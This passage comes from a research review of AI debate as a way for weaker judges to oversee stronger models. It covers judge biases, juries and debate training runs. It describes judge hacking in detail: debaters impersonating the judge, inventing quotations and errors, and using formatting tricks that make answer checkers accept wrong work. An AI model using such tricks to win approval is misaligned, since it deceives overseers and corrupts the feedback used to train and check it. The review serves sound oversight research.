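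These measures show only how well the judge agrees with reference labels, which vary in quality. Kenton and colleagues used an automatic answer checker. *JoyFrontBench* (2026), a test of coding agents, compares its AI judge with human verdicts. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares its judges' scores with GPT-4o's, so a judge could agree perfectly and still share all of GPT-4o's mistakes.

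Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues think judge accuracy is the wrong way to compare debate with other methods. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to defend on a sample of school mathematics problems, it chose the correct one more than 90% of the time. A judge who believed everything it said would therefore be over 90% accurate, but the model would have no incentive to be honest, since the judge would also believe a lie.

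The agent score difference is a proposed direct measure of a model's incentive to argue for the true answer. Researchers have the same model argue for the true answer and, separately, for the false one, then compare how strongly the judge believes the model each time. If the judge gives the true answer a probability of 80% when the model defends it, and the false answer 60% when the model defends that, the difference is ln 0.8 − ln 0.6, or about 0.29. The two probabilities need not add up to 100% because they come from different conversations. The difference is zero for a judge who believes everything the model argues.

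When identical debaters speak simultaneously, the judge sees the same transcript whichever side a given debater is on, and the new measure is equivalent to scoring the judge's beliefs. The two measures differ for consultancy. In a small trial with 100 questions and GPT-4o mini as the judge, debate gave the model the strongest incentive to be honest, and consultancy gave it a weaker incentive than leaving the judge without advice. The trial measured how well models lie when prompted to, and a model that learned to deceive its judge during training might lie much better.

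## How judges go wrong

A judge's random mistakes mostly cancel out over many verdicts, but mistakes that most judges make in the same situation do not. The post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* therefore treats the two as separate problems. Collecting enough human judgements deals with the random mistakes, but the procedure also has to stay safe when judges are wrong in the same direction.

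Researchers call it judge hacking when debaters win by exploiting such systematic errors instead of by being right. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is the default outcome of training with debate unless the rules restrict the players.

### Judges who already have an opinion

In a 2026 experiment, Carro and colleagues tested whether debate can correct people who start with a false belief. Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. The researchers chose ten scientific and technological developments, such as quantum computers and lab-grown embryo models, and wrote one true and one false general statement about each, followed by ten pairs of narrower statements. Someone who believes that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft, for example, will probably also get a question about 1970s aviation policy wrong.

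Each participant first picked one of the two general statements, which split them into people with a true general belief and people with a false one. The groups were roughly equal in size, and where they were not, a script removed answers at random from the larger group. Participants then picked one of two narrower statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. After reading a debate with three speeches of up to 100 words from each side, they picked and rated again. The experiment had five versions and 507 participants in total, each of whom judged one dispute.

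| Format | General belief | Judges | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | True | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate | False | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Consultancy | True | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Consultancy | False | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |

Of the 92 people who read a debate, 19 moved from the wrong statement to the right one and only four moved the other way. Most of the net gain came from people with a false general belief, so debate didn't just reassure those who were already right. With a lone adviser (consultancy), 16 people moved towards the truth and 18 away from it. Average confidence still rose more after consultancy, from 57 to 73, than after debate, from 58 to 68.

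The improvement within the debate group is the best-supported of these results. The comparison with consultancy is less certain because the debate group started ten points lower and had more room to improve. The groups finished nine points apart, which could easily be chance with so few people. With 92 judges, even the final 57.6% is compatible with anything from about 47% to 68%, so the judges could still have been guessing.

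The answer key may also contain errors, since no domain expert checked the statements. In the aviation example, the "false" statement is that the United States funded research into supersonic airliners and then decided they were not viable. The government did fund one, the Boeing 2707, until Congress ended the funding in 1971, so a judge who chose that statement had good reason to.

In another version, Carro and colleagues asked people after the debate about a different question on the same topic. People were right 58.4% of the time, about as often as on the debated question, but this was not significantly better than chance. It would be useful if corrections carried over like this, because nobody can debate every question that a false belief affects.

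One partial remedy is to act only on verdicts the judge is sure of. Among people who had read debates, verdicts were correct 61.3% of the time overall, 74% when confidence was at least 75, and 75% when it was at least 85. The stricter cut-off kept only 27.6% of the verdicts. That won't work for someone who needs a ruling on every claim, though it may for someone with more claims than they can use.

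*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* describes a similar test on COVID-19, a subject on which people had much stronger opinions. The researchers selected 68 judges from 650 candidates, 34 with mainstream views and 34 who doubted the scientific consensus. Together they judged 448 debates and 448 consultancies. The advisers and debaters were copies of GPT-4o with access to reference sources.

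| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Doubters | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

The paper's abstract describes the improvement as largest for people with mainstream views, at 15.2 points against 4.7 for doubters. These figures are debate's final lead over consultancy. Debate itself helped both groups by about 7 points, and the leads differ because consultancy harmed the mainstream group and helped the doubters. When judges began with the right answer and the lone adviser argued for the wrong one, mainstream judges kept the right answer only 39.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for doubters. Nobody knows why the mainstream group gave in so easily, and a statistical test of whether debate's advantage differs between the groups was inconclusive (p = 0.13).

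The COVID-19 results are weaker evidence that debate overcomes bias than they appear, because the two groups started almost equally accurate. A person can trust vaccines and still not know whether a homemade mask filters as well as a surgical one. Carro and colleagues wrote their narrower statements to follow from the general ones, so their groups started 42 points apart and there was a bias for debate to correct.

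The conference abstract and the preprint also differ on who judged the climate claims. The abstract reports that human judges did 4 to 10 points better with debate than with consultancy across COVID-19 and climate change claims. In the preprint, people judged only the COVID-19 claims, and models judged the climate claims.

### When the judge is a model

Carro and colleagues also had language models judge their debates, collecting over 75,000 verdicts. All the judges were weaker models than the debaters. In one condition, the judges simply answered. In another, the system prompt told half the judges to hold a true general belief about the topic and the other half to hold a false one.

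| Judge | No planted belief | Planted belief |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% → 90.4%* | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1%* |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.9% | 53.8% → 60.9%* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 79.0% | 52.3% → 50.8% |

Small open models did worse. Without a planted belief, Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5% after reading the debates, and debate did not significantly improve any of the three open models.

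The starting figures in the last column are low because of the design, since average accuracy has to be near 50% if half of the judges receive a false belief and mostly follow it. The results for the judges with false beliefs are more useful. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. GPT-5.2's fell from 16.7% to 5.6% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1% to 8.1%, so these two followed the false belief more often after hearing both sides. With a lone adviser, however, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 11% to 21%.

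It is hard to know how much of this is stubbornness, because the judges were prompted both to answer authentically from the assigned point of view and to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons. A model that keeps a false belief under those instructions may just be following the first one, which is little evidence of how a model would behave with a false belief that nobody had assigned.

Model judges look better in the COVID-19 experiment. GPT-4o judged debates with 69.8% accuracy without a persona, about the same as people (70.1%). When the researchers gave it the age, politics and COVID-19 opinions of a real participant, its accuracy was 77.3%, or 78.5% if the debaters also knew this persona. Debate beat consultancy for every model judge, and by 19 points for the small Qwen2.5-7B.

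After a debate, the large models without a persona or planted belief were more accurate than people in Carro and colleagues' experiment and about as accurate as people in the COVID-19 study. Carro and colleagues present their models' lead over people as consistent with the COVID-19 study, but only the models with personas had such a lead there. Personas raised accuracy in the COVID-19 study but lowered it to roughly human level in Carro and colleagues' experiment. That may be because a COVID-19 persona was a set of opinions that seldom settled the claim being debated, while the belief planted in Carro and colleagues' models pointed directly to one of the two answers.

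Studies also disagree about whether debate beats consultancy when a model is the judge. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, debate did not beat consultancy with Claude Sonnet 4, the only model they tested both ways. They suspect that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information, and that their judges already knew most of the facts from training. This would also fit the COVID-19 result, because those debaters could cite sources the judge had not seen.

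Hidden information also explains much of debate's early promise. In the 2024 experiments by Khan and colleagues, only the debaters could read the story, so each quotation gave the judge new information. The same year, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues extended the work to mathematics, logic and code, where the judge could see everything the debaters could. There, debate improved little on the judge answering alone, and it could lower accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. A large gain with a hidden text mainly shows that debaters can pass on facts, whereas a judge who already has the proof needs help with the reasoning.

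### Who speaks first

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about four short detective stories. One model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The judges had not read the story and earned a small bonus for naming the culprit correctly. They were right 63% of the time when the model accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

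Judges chose the true side about 60% of the time when it spoke first and about 40% of the time when it spoke second. Speaking order may not have caused this gap, because the order never changed within a story. The true side opened in two of the stories and the false side opened in the other two, so the gap could have appeared because the first two mysteries were easier. A general preference for the first speaker would also explain it well, and four stories aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Either way, the judges were right only about half of the time, which is no better than guessing.

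The effect of speaking order varied in other experiments. In Carro and colleagues' earlier debates on moral questions, with a model as judge, the second speaker usually had the advantage. In the COVID-19 experiment, whether the correct debater spoke first affected GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge more than Qwen2.5-7B's. No fixed handicap for one speaker would correct all of these judges.

Showing simultaneous speeches in both orders, as Carro and colleagues did in their 2026 experiment, corrects for a judge's preference for either the first or the second speaker. A model can judge each order afresh, but a person remembers the first version, so human judging needs a different judge for each order. If the verdict changes with the order, the argument hasn't settled the dispute. The order can't be swapped when speakers take turns, because a reply makes no sense before the speech it answers.

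### Polish and length

Liu and colleagues' main question was whether a debater can win votes through presentation alone. They started with one plain debate for each story, then rewrote the arguments and rebuttals of one side, using one of four methods:

- anchoring, which uses information introduced early on to shape how the judge takes later evidence
- fallacies, such as a false choice between two options or a distorted version of the opponent's case
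- jargon, meaning technical or legal language that adds no reasoning
- verbosity, meaning longer speeches

They applied each method to the true side in some debates and to the false side in others. On average, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2. Verbosity had the largest estimated effect, at 11.1 points, and fallacies had the smallest, at 7.1. None of the four effects was statistically significant by itself, and the differences between them could easily be due to chance.

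Three features of the design make the result hard to apply to a real debate. Liu and colleagues first tried the rewritten debates on six language models and kept a debate only if it moved at least one model towards the slanted side and none away from it, so the human judges saw only debates that had already swayed at least one model. The longer speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, which a sensible judge might count. Most importantly, the opponent's speeches were unchanged from the plain debate, so the opponent could not point out a fallacy or ask what a piece of jargon meant, as debate relies on opponents to do. The experiment shows that presentation can sway judges when nobody challenges it.

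Judges seldom noticed the tricks. About 30% could name the slanted side afterwards, and 11% could name the method. Those who correctly identified the slanted side had voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Spotting a trick may protect a judge, but Liu and colleagues asked only after the verdict, so people who had already rejected a side may have been readier to call it biased.

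*This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) is more reassuring about how much polish sways judges. The study matched Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model released in 2024, against 20 experienced human debaters in 100 Oxford-style debates of six turns each. Five people rated every debate, with the speakers' identities removed. The model generally beat the human debaters on clarity, confidence and formality, and was level with them on most measures of substance, including evidence and originality. It won 51.2% of the time and came sixth out of 21 by average score.

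The model was ahead on presentation and level on substance but did not win clearly more than half of its debates, so presentation seems to have counted for little with these raters. That model was from 2024, though, and current models may have a larger lead in presentation. Oxford-style motions have no answer key, so the ratings can't show whether the better case was the true one. Raters' own opinions tended to move towards whichever side they thought had won, whether a person or the model had argued it.

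Liu and colleagues suggest giving debate judges a checklist, like those that have made court judges' rulings more consistent. A debate judge could rate the evidence, the logic and the replies separately before deciding. In their data, people who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for people who relied on things such as motive or opportunity. Nobody has shown that telling judges to look for physical evidence would help. The two groups may have differed in other ways, and in four stories the physical evidence may have pointed to the culprit by chance.

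### Checking too little

In a small experiment with imaginary countries, a little checking led to worse judging than no checking at all, even though a judge who checks nothing has to take one debater's word over the other's.

The experimenter had a model write page-long descriptions of three fictional continents, including their governments, wars and trade disputes, and then 106 questions about them. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B read the description and debated each question, one defending the right answer and the other a plausible wrong one. The judge saw only the debate, but could ask a helper whether the description supported a particular assertion. The helper, another copy of the same model, had access to the description and could reply "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The table gives the share of debates that the dishonest side won.

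| Judge | No questions | 1 question | 2 questions | 5 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | not tested |

The experimenter then read the debates that judges had decided correctly without questions but wrongly with them. In about 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes, the judge had checked a true or nearly true assertion by the honest side and received a "no". In one case it asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a fine in iron "without dispute". The text recorded the payment but didn't say whether anyone disputed it. The helper should have replied "not addressed", but it replied "no", which made the honest debater appear to be lying.

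The smaller judge mostly failed in another way. In about 80% of its new mistakes, it checked a true but irrelevant claim from the dishonest side, the helper confirmed it, and the judge then trusted the rest of that side's case. People do this too. A speaker who gets the dates and names right can seem reliable about the conclusion.

The helper's errors account for a good part of the larger judge's drop in accuracy, and a better helper might remove that part. Checking also had very little room to improve accuracy, because a judge who knew nothing about these continents still picked the right answer 98% of the time from the debate alone. This suggests that the dishonest debaters were not very good at misleading the judge. The perfect score with 20 questions comes from only 39 debates, and a judge with a 1.9% error rate would be expected to make fewer than one mistake in that many anyway.

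The judges also chose what to check. In the dispute over the cubic, the judge made only one check too, but the skeptic had chosen the point and the proponent's answer depended on it. A judge with few checks would probably do better to use them on points that the debaters agree are decisive. If they agree on none, the judge could ask the other side after each check whether the result makes any difference.

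### Whether a jury would do better

In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, proposes replacing the single judge with a jury of people, because debaters could steer an argument towards one judge's blind spots. A debater can't aim at every juror's blind spots at once if they differ, but if the jurors share one, adding up their votes can make the error worse.

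Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result, shows that when jurors' mistakes are independent, adding jurors makes a majority vote more reliable if each juror is more likely to be right than wrong, and less reliable if each is more likely to be wrong. If each juror has a 60% chance of being right, a majority vote is right 65% of the time with three jurors, 71% with seven, and about 98% with 101. If each has only a 40% chance, a majority vote among seven jurors is right 29% of the time.

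Shared misconceptions can make a jury less accurate than its individual members, even when those members are usually right. In a hypothetical set of questions, each juror has a 90% chance of being right on half of them and a 30% chance on the other half, which involve a common misconception. A single juror is right 60% of the time on average. A jury of seven gets almost all of the first half right but only 13% of the second half, for an average of 56%. A debater who can choose the subject will choose one like those in the second half, where the jury is usually wrong.

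Voudouris also wrote a paper with Kristin Witte and Elif Akata on judge hacking. According to Carro and colleagues, it leaves open whether to weight votes by confidence, how varied the jurors should be, whether they should talk to each other, and whether to mix people with AI systems. Carro and colleagues' experiment gives some early evidence on all four.

After the experiment, the researchers put human participants who had read the same debate into groups of three, 72 in all. The majority vote was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, and the latter was the best final result of any method. However, weighting improved the final result by only two groups, from 45 to 47.

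Most of the 20-point rise came from the debates. In the three versions of the experiment that supplied the voters, individuals were right about 48% of the time before the debate and 59% after it. The vote was less accurate than an individual before the debate and slightly more accurate after it, as Condorcet's theorem predicts when individual accuracy rises from below 50% to above it. For three independent jurors who are each right 59% of the time, the theorem predicts 63%, almost exactly the observed figure. The comparison is approximate because only two thirds of those individuals ended up in a group.

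Discussing the question did not make human judges more accurate. Groups of two to four people discussed it for three to ten minutes after reading the debate, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. When one person discussed the question with two language models instead, accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the change was not significant.

Carro and colleagues planted beliefs in their panels of model judges so that a one-judge majority was right in half of the panels and wrong in the other half. With three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a simple vote after the debate was right 53.8% of the time and a weighted vote 55.3%. Free discussion left accuracy at about 50%. Requiring a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. The drop came from panels that had started with a correct majority, where accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. Panels of seven judges did no better than panels of three.

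Discussion mostly made judges conform. In panels of three copies, judges in the minority changed their answer 25.1% of the time and judges in the majority 8.2%. When the panel had to agree, those figures became 53.8% and 5.1%. Being right did not protect a minority judge:

| Panel | Correct minority judges who gave way | Incorrect minority judges who gave way |
|---|---|---|
| 3 copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
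| 7 copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| 3 judges, mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| 7 judges, mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In the panels of copies, correct judges in the minority gave way more often than incorrect ones, even though they had reported slightly more confidence. Carro and colleagues suggest this may challenge the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They also mention a more mundane explanation, that judges with a planted false belief may have held on to it more firmly. With three copies, the difference could also be due to chance.

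Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3% when the judges were different models, but lowered it from 50.9% to 48.1% when they were copies of the same model. This fits Voudouris's argument that jurors need different weaknesses. However, the mixed judges also had personas of different ages and backgrounds, so it is unclear whether the models or the personas caused the improvement.

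The theory most clearly recommends independent votes from varied jurors, but Carro and colleagues held votes only among copies of one model. *SLMJury* (2026) tested votes among different small models, but these models judged whether an answer was correct, without a debate beforehand. The best of ten three-model juries was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single model. The strongest models shared most of their mistakes, so voting could correct few of them. Juries of people may be more varied.

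The debaters in Carro and colleagues' experiment argued for statements they had not chosen. Carro and colleagues point out that their results therefore describe average performance, whereas Voudouris and colleagues worry about the worst case. A debater trained to win could search for claims that jurors tend to get wrong together, and a larger jury would only make the wrong verdict on those claims more certain.

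## What happens when debaters are trained to win

A judge that gets one verdict in a hundred wrong is good enough for many purposes but may not be good enough for training a model. Training makes whatever the judge approves more common, including what it approves by mistake.

Training a model to win can quickly make a trick that fools the judge more common. Suppose 99% of a model's answers are ordinary and 1% use a trick, such as calling a false step well known. The judge approves the 60% of ordinary answers that are right and rejects the rest, but it approves every trick answer, even though all of them are wrong. If each round of training scales the share of each kind of answer in proportion to its approval rate, the ratio of trick answers to ordinary ones grows by a factor of 1/0.6, or about 1.67, per round.

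| Rounds of training | Answers using the trick | Answers the judge approves | Answers that are right | Verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 60% | 59% | 99% |
| 9 | 50% | 80% | 30% | 50% |
| 18 | 99% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 1% |

The judge has one blind spot, which stays the same throughout training, but by the end nearly all of the model's answers fall into it. Anyone who watched only the approval rate would think training was going very well.

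A measurable sign of judge hacking is that the debaters' reward rises while the judge's agreement with the truth falls. Kenton and colleagues watch for that fall in the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient.

### Which mistakes a model finds

A model can only exploit a judge's mistakes if it runs into them. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested whether this makes hacking predictable by training a small Qwen model on mathematics with several model judges and no skeptic. The judges were given the correct answer and only had to compare the model's answer with it, yet one of them accepted a single opening brace as correct on 63% of problems.

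For each of 14 such tricks, Lyu and colleagues multiplied the share of the model's answers that used it by the share of problems on which it fooled the judge. The model gave 256 answers per training step, so a trick that appears in 1% of them and works 60% of the time earns about 1.5 undeserved rewards per step. In 12 of the main runs, at least one trick took hold, and the first to do so always had the highest product. The trick that fooled the judge most often was the first to take hold in only six of those runs.

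A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether it could be tricked. Of two related judges, the more accurate one (97.9% against 93.3%) was fooled by a trick in all three of its runs on hard problems, while the less accurate one was fooled in only one run. The more accurate judge happened to be much more easily fooled by the brace.

Every takeover happened on hard problems. The training method compares each answer with seven other attempts at the same problem. Most attempts at a hard problem fail, so an approved trick stands out. Lyu and colleagues calculate that such a trick counted about 2.6 times as much on a hard problem as on an easy one. This is a worry for debate because people mostly want to use it for questions that models find hard to answer honestly.

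Lyu and colleagues found that the tricks appeared on their own in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so they had to teach the model to use them by fine-tuning it on examples. A more capable model might find tricks that nobody has listed.

A model that has learned to fool a judge seems to be able to do so easily on new questions too. Kenton and colleagues repeated their training with only a fifth of the problems. A model rewarded for correct answers did much worse on new problems than on its training problems, but the gap was smaller for a model rewarded by a judge. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be much the same on every question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific.

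### Google DeepMind's training runs

The experiment that produced the cubic dispute is the strongest evidence so far that a skeptic can hold back judge hacking. Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they did not train. The judge alone could solve about 67% of the problems. The model in training started slightly below that and soon overtook it. Kenton and colleagues wanted to imitate a developer that uses its previous model to supervise the next one.

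The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students, and half of them were kept for testing. The researchers compared four ways of rewarding the proponent:

- With no skeptic, the judge reads the solution and votes on whether the final answer is right.
- In a debate, a skeptic adds a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words before the judge votes.
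- In a debate with a rebuttal, the proponent also answers the critique.
- With true labels, a program checks the final answer and there is no judge. This gives a rough upper limit.

The proponent and the skeptic each reasoned privately before writing anything the other side or the judge could read. Except in the true-label run, the researchers used the answer key only for measurement.

| Reward | Peak accuracy on test problems | Lower end of 95% interval |
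|---|---|---|
| Judge, no skeptic | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Judge, with debate | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| True labels | 77.3% | 75.9% |

The paper's headline figure, that debate recovered 45% of the performance gap, comes from this table. True labels beat the judge alone by 4.67 points and debate beat it by 2.11, which is 45% of 4.67. This ratio of two small differences is very uncertain. Taking the published intervals at face value, the share could range from about 17% to 74%. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, so the real interval is wider. They also had only one run with true labels.

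They consider the 2-point gain less important than what happened after the peak, and this seems right. Without a skeptic, accuracy fell after its peak while the reward kept climbing. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak for many more steps, and so did the judge's agreement with the truth. Knowing when to stop at the peak requires an answer key, and anyone who had one would use it as the reward. A developer without one has to guess when to stop, so it matters a great deal whether stopping late ruins the model.

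Part of this stability could come from slower training rather than from the skeptic. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate by three quarters to keep two-player training stable, and only about half of each batch trained the proponent's solutions. These changes would probably slow hacking even without a skeptic. The three runs without one differed only in their random seeds, so we can't tell from them by how much. Slower training doesn't obviously explain the higher peak, though.

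Two simpler remedies failed. Asking the proponent to write short numbered steps, which should have made checking easier, led to a lower peak and a faster decline. Training against a skeptic that did not learn worked no better than training without a skeptic, though Kenton and colleagues tried this only in preliminary runs.

### What the two sides learned

When trained without a skeptic, the proponent learned to impersonate the judge or the absent opponent in its solutions. About 90% of its solutions did this by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's own replies shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and mostly repeated the proponent's steps.

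In one example, a boss puts letters 1 to 9 on top of a secretary's pile, in that order, during the day. Whenever there is time, the secretary types the top letter. At lunch the secretary mentions having typed letter 8, and the problem is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The proponent answered 2⁷ = 128, because each of letters 1 to 7 is either still in the pile or not. It assumed that letter 9 arrives next and that the secretary types it first. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or the boss may bring it at any point in the afternoon. Each possible set of k older letters left in the pile therefore allows k + 2 orders instead of one, and the total is 704.

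After its calculation, the proponent added an imaginary opponent who "can't find flaws" and an imaginary judge who calls the logic clean. It predicted an "easy win" and trailed off with "To be REWARDED." The real judge approved the solution without noticing that its own description put letter 9 last in the afternoon, while the solution put it first.

With a skeptic present, the proponent dropped these habits, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The skeptic learned to point out steps the proponent had skipped, which often convinced the judge. It also learned to quibble about wording, such as whether "numbers" meant real or complex numbers. Quibbles won some of the judge's votes but seldom a majority. In one version, the skeptic was prompted to confirm correct solutions, but the constant-sum reward favored objecting, and it ended up behaving just like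 a skeptic prompted to attack.

The balance between the two sides was fragile. In early runs with no word limit, the skeptic's critiques grew longer until it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. The proponent could learn little when it lost whether it was right or wrong. Kenton and colleagues restored the balance by setting a limit and penalising every word over it. With a limit of 150 words, the skeptic became more aggressive, using bold type and emphatic language, and sometimes dominated again, though the proponent's accuracy did not fall.

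A skeptic that can't explain an error within the word limit will lose to a wrong solution. This experiment may understate the problem, because a hundred words were plenty to explain that a cubic has only one real root, while a subtle error in a long argument might take several hundred. Kenton and colleagues see the limit as a stopgap and want a way to balance the game that doesn't restrict what the skeptic can explain.

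### Weaker judges and truthful skeptics

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to under 50 words, so that it could hardly solve a problem alone. Without a skeptic, the model hacked this judge very quickly. A critique helped, and a critique followed by a rebuttal helped more. With the rebuttal, the proponent became nearly as accurate as it had in ordinary debates with the full-strength judge. In preliminary runs, a rebuttal did not help the full-strength judge, presumably because that judge already resisted hacking without one.

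Against the weakened judge, the skeptic mostly bluffed. It invented quotations from the solution, falsely accused the proponent of misreading the problem, and wrote in capitals. When given a rebuttal, the proponent replied in the same tone. The judge still went back to checking the mathematics, so the rebuttal seems to have helped by cancelling the effect of the skeptic's speech.

In another test, the prompt told the proponent to give wrong answers and hide the error. Training overrode this instruction, and accuracy recovered to about its usual peak with or without a skeptic. An instruction in a prompt is easy to unlearn, though, and Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test. But a skeptic told to mislead the weakened judge kept inventing errors throughout training, and the judge kept believing it, although the proponent still improved.

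The most discouraging result came from training a skeptic with the answer key. The researchers froze the proponent and tried two rewards. The skeptic learned reasonably well when rewarded for saying correctly whether a solution was right, but improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the right verdict. The slow improvement fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that a skeptic that knows more than the judge helps only if the judge checks what it says. Kenton and colleagues suspect that their judge was too hard to persuade, or that its votes were too noisy to learn from. If so, a better skeptic alone would not close the remaining gap to training with true labels.

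### A similar experiment with a dishonest skeptic

At about the same time, Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment and found that judge hacking got worse. They trained an open model, Qwen3-30B, to play both sides on questions from MATH, a standard set of competition problems, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as judge. The proponent's accuracy rose, and the results of debate training fell between those of training without a skeptic and training with true labels, as they did at Google DeepMind.

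The skeptic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In the longer format, the skeptic often began by agreeing that the solution looked correct, then attacked the solution in the last speech of the debate, when the proponent could no longer reply.

The proponent kept improving even though the judge rejected most of its correct work, because training only requires the judge to approve correct answers more often than wrong ones. If the judge approves 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones (invented figures), a correct solution is still five times as likely to be approved. Such a judge could train a useful model, but its verdict would be too unreliable to settle an actual dispute.

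Kenton and colleagues attribute the different outcomes to the data and the models. Qwen3-30B could already solve most of the MATH questions, so Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, a few hundred words, to leave room for improvement. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and more capable models, so they did not need this limit. They also updated all of the model's parameters.

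The word limit probably matters at least as much. Kenton and colleagues' skeptic came to dominate when it had no word limit, on the same hard problems and with the same capable models. Their successful runs limited it to 150 words, much less than Wells and colleagues' skeptic had. The two experiments therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest, since a skeptic allowed to write enough won by exploiting the judge in both. The evidence from Wells and colleagues is also weaker, because their main results come from one random seed and they put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for training without a skeptic.

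### Picking the most persuasive speeches

Training runs are expensive, and it is hard to tell which part of a debate produced the result. In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a research group working on scalable oversight, therefore substituted for training by generating many speeches and picking the ones that did best with the judge. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. To simulate a strong skeptic, the group picked the most damaging of, say, ten critiques, and to simulate a strong proponent, it picked the solution that survived best. The judge, a smaller Qwen model, answered only yes or no, and the group measured its confidence from the probabilities of those two words. This cost about $500 per question, so the main results cover only 28 questions.

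With no skeptic, picking the solutions that the judge liked best improved accuracy by about 20 points on visual puzzles. On programming problems, it lowered accuracy even as the judge's approval rose. Adding a critique removed this effect. A rebuttal helped further on programming and puzzles but hurt on proofs written in Lean, where letting the proponent think for longer worked better than debate.

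Choosing the most damaging critique, however, made almost no difference compared with taking an ordinary one. Follow-up work by the same group found that averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques improved accuracy a lot, while searching for the most damaging one added very little, except on programming problems with a rebuttal. This fits poorly with the theory, in which much of the benefit comes from the skeptic's desire to win.

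One of the group's examples shows how a damaging critique can win. A program used a guessed formula for the average number of steps in a random walk. One critique tried several small cases, concluded that the formula matched them, and left the judge 59% confident in the program. Another gave a case where the formula produces 6, claimed that the right answer was 4, and reduced the judge's confidence to zero. The formula does fail there, but the right answer is 5, because the walk starts between two endpoints, reaches one in a single step, and needs four more on average to reach the other. The judge had no chance to work this out, and a made-up number might have persuaded it just as well.

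These results are hard to reconcile with Kenton and colleagues' view that the skeptic must learn alongside the proponent. However, picking from a few dozen speeches can only find tricks a model already uses occasionally, while training can build a habit over thousands of questions. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges this, and adds that its questions may have been too easy for a stronger skeptic to matter, or its sample too small to detect a modest benefit. Kenton and colleagues' evidence on this point is also preliminary, so the question remains open.

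Refutation also contributed little to an earlier success. Arnesen and colleagues trained a small Llama model without an answer key. At each turn, the model wrote two alternative speeches and played out the debate from both, and training shifted it towards the speech that left the judge more confident in the model's side. After training, the model won 67% of its debates against its own earlier and later versions, up from 31%, and judge accuracy rose by 4 points. Training a lone adviser the same way made it more persuasive but did not make the judge more accurate.

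The debaters had learned to show more evidence. Their speeches contained 96% more quoted words than before training, while the lone adviser's contained 70% fewer, and nearly everything the adviser quoted in its second speech repeated its first. As with other debates over a text hidden from the judge, the benefit of quoting more would not carry over to a proof that the judge can already see.

### Noticing the failure without an answer key

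Researchers with an answer key can see when the judge is wrong. On open questions they have to look for indirect signs, and the most useful may come from a second judge that the debaters never train against. Arnesen and colleagues compared win rates under their own judge with win rates under an unmodified GPT-4o. The correlation was 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for lone advisers, which suggests that the advisers had partly learned what worked on one particular judge. A model that keeps gaining with its training judge but not with another is probably hacking the training judge. Gains with both judges don't rule out hacking, because the two may share a weakness, such as a preference for long speeches.

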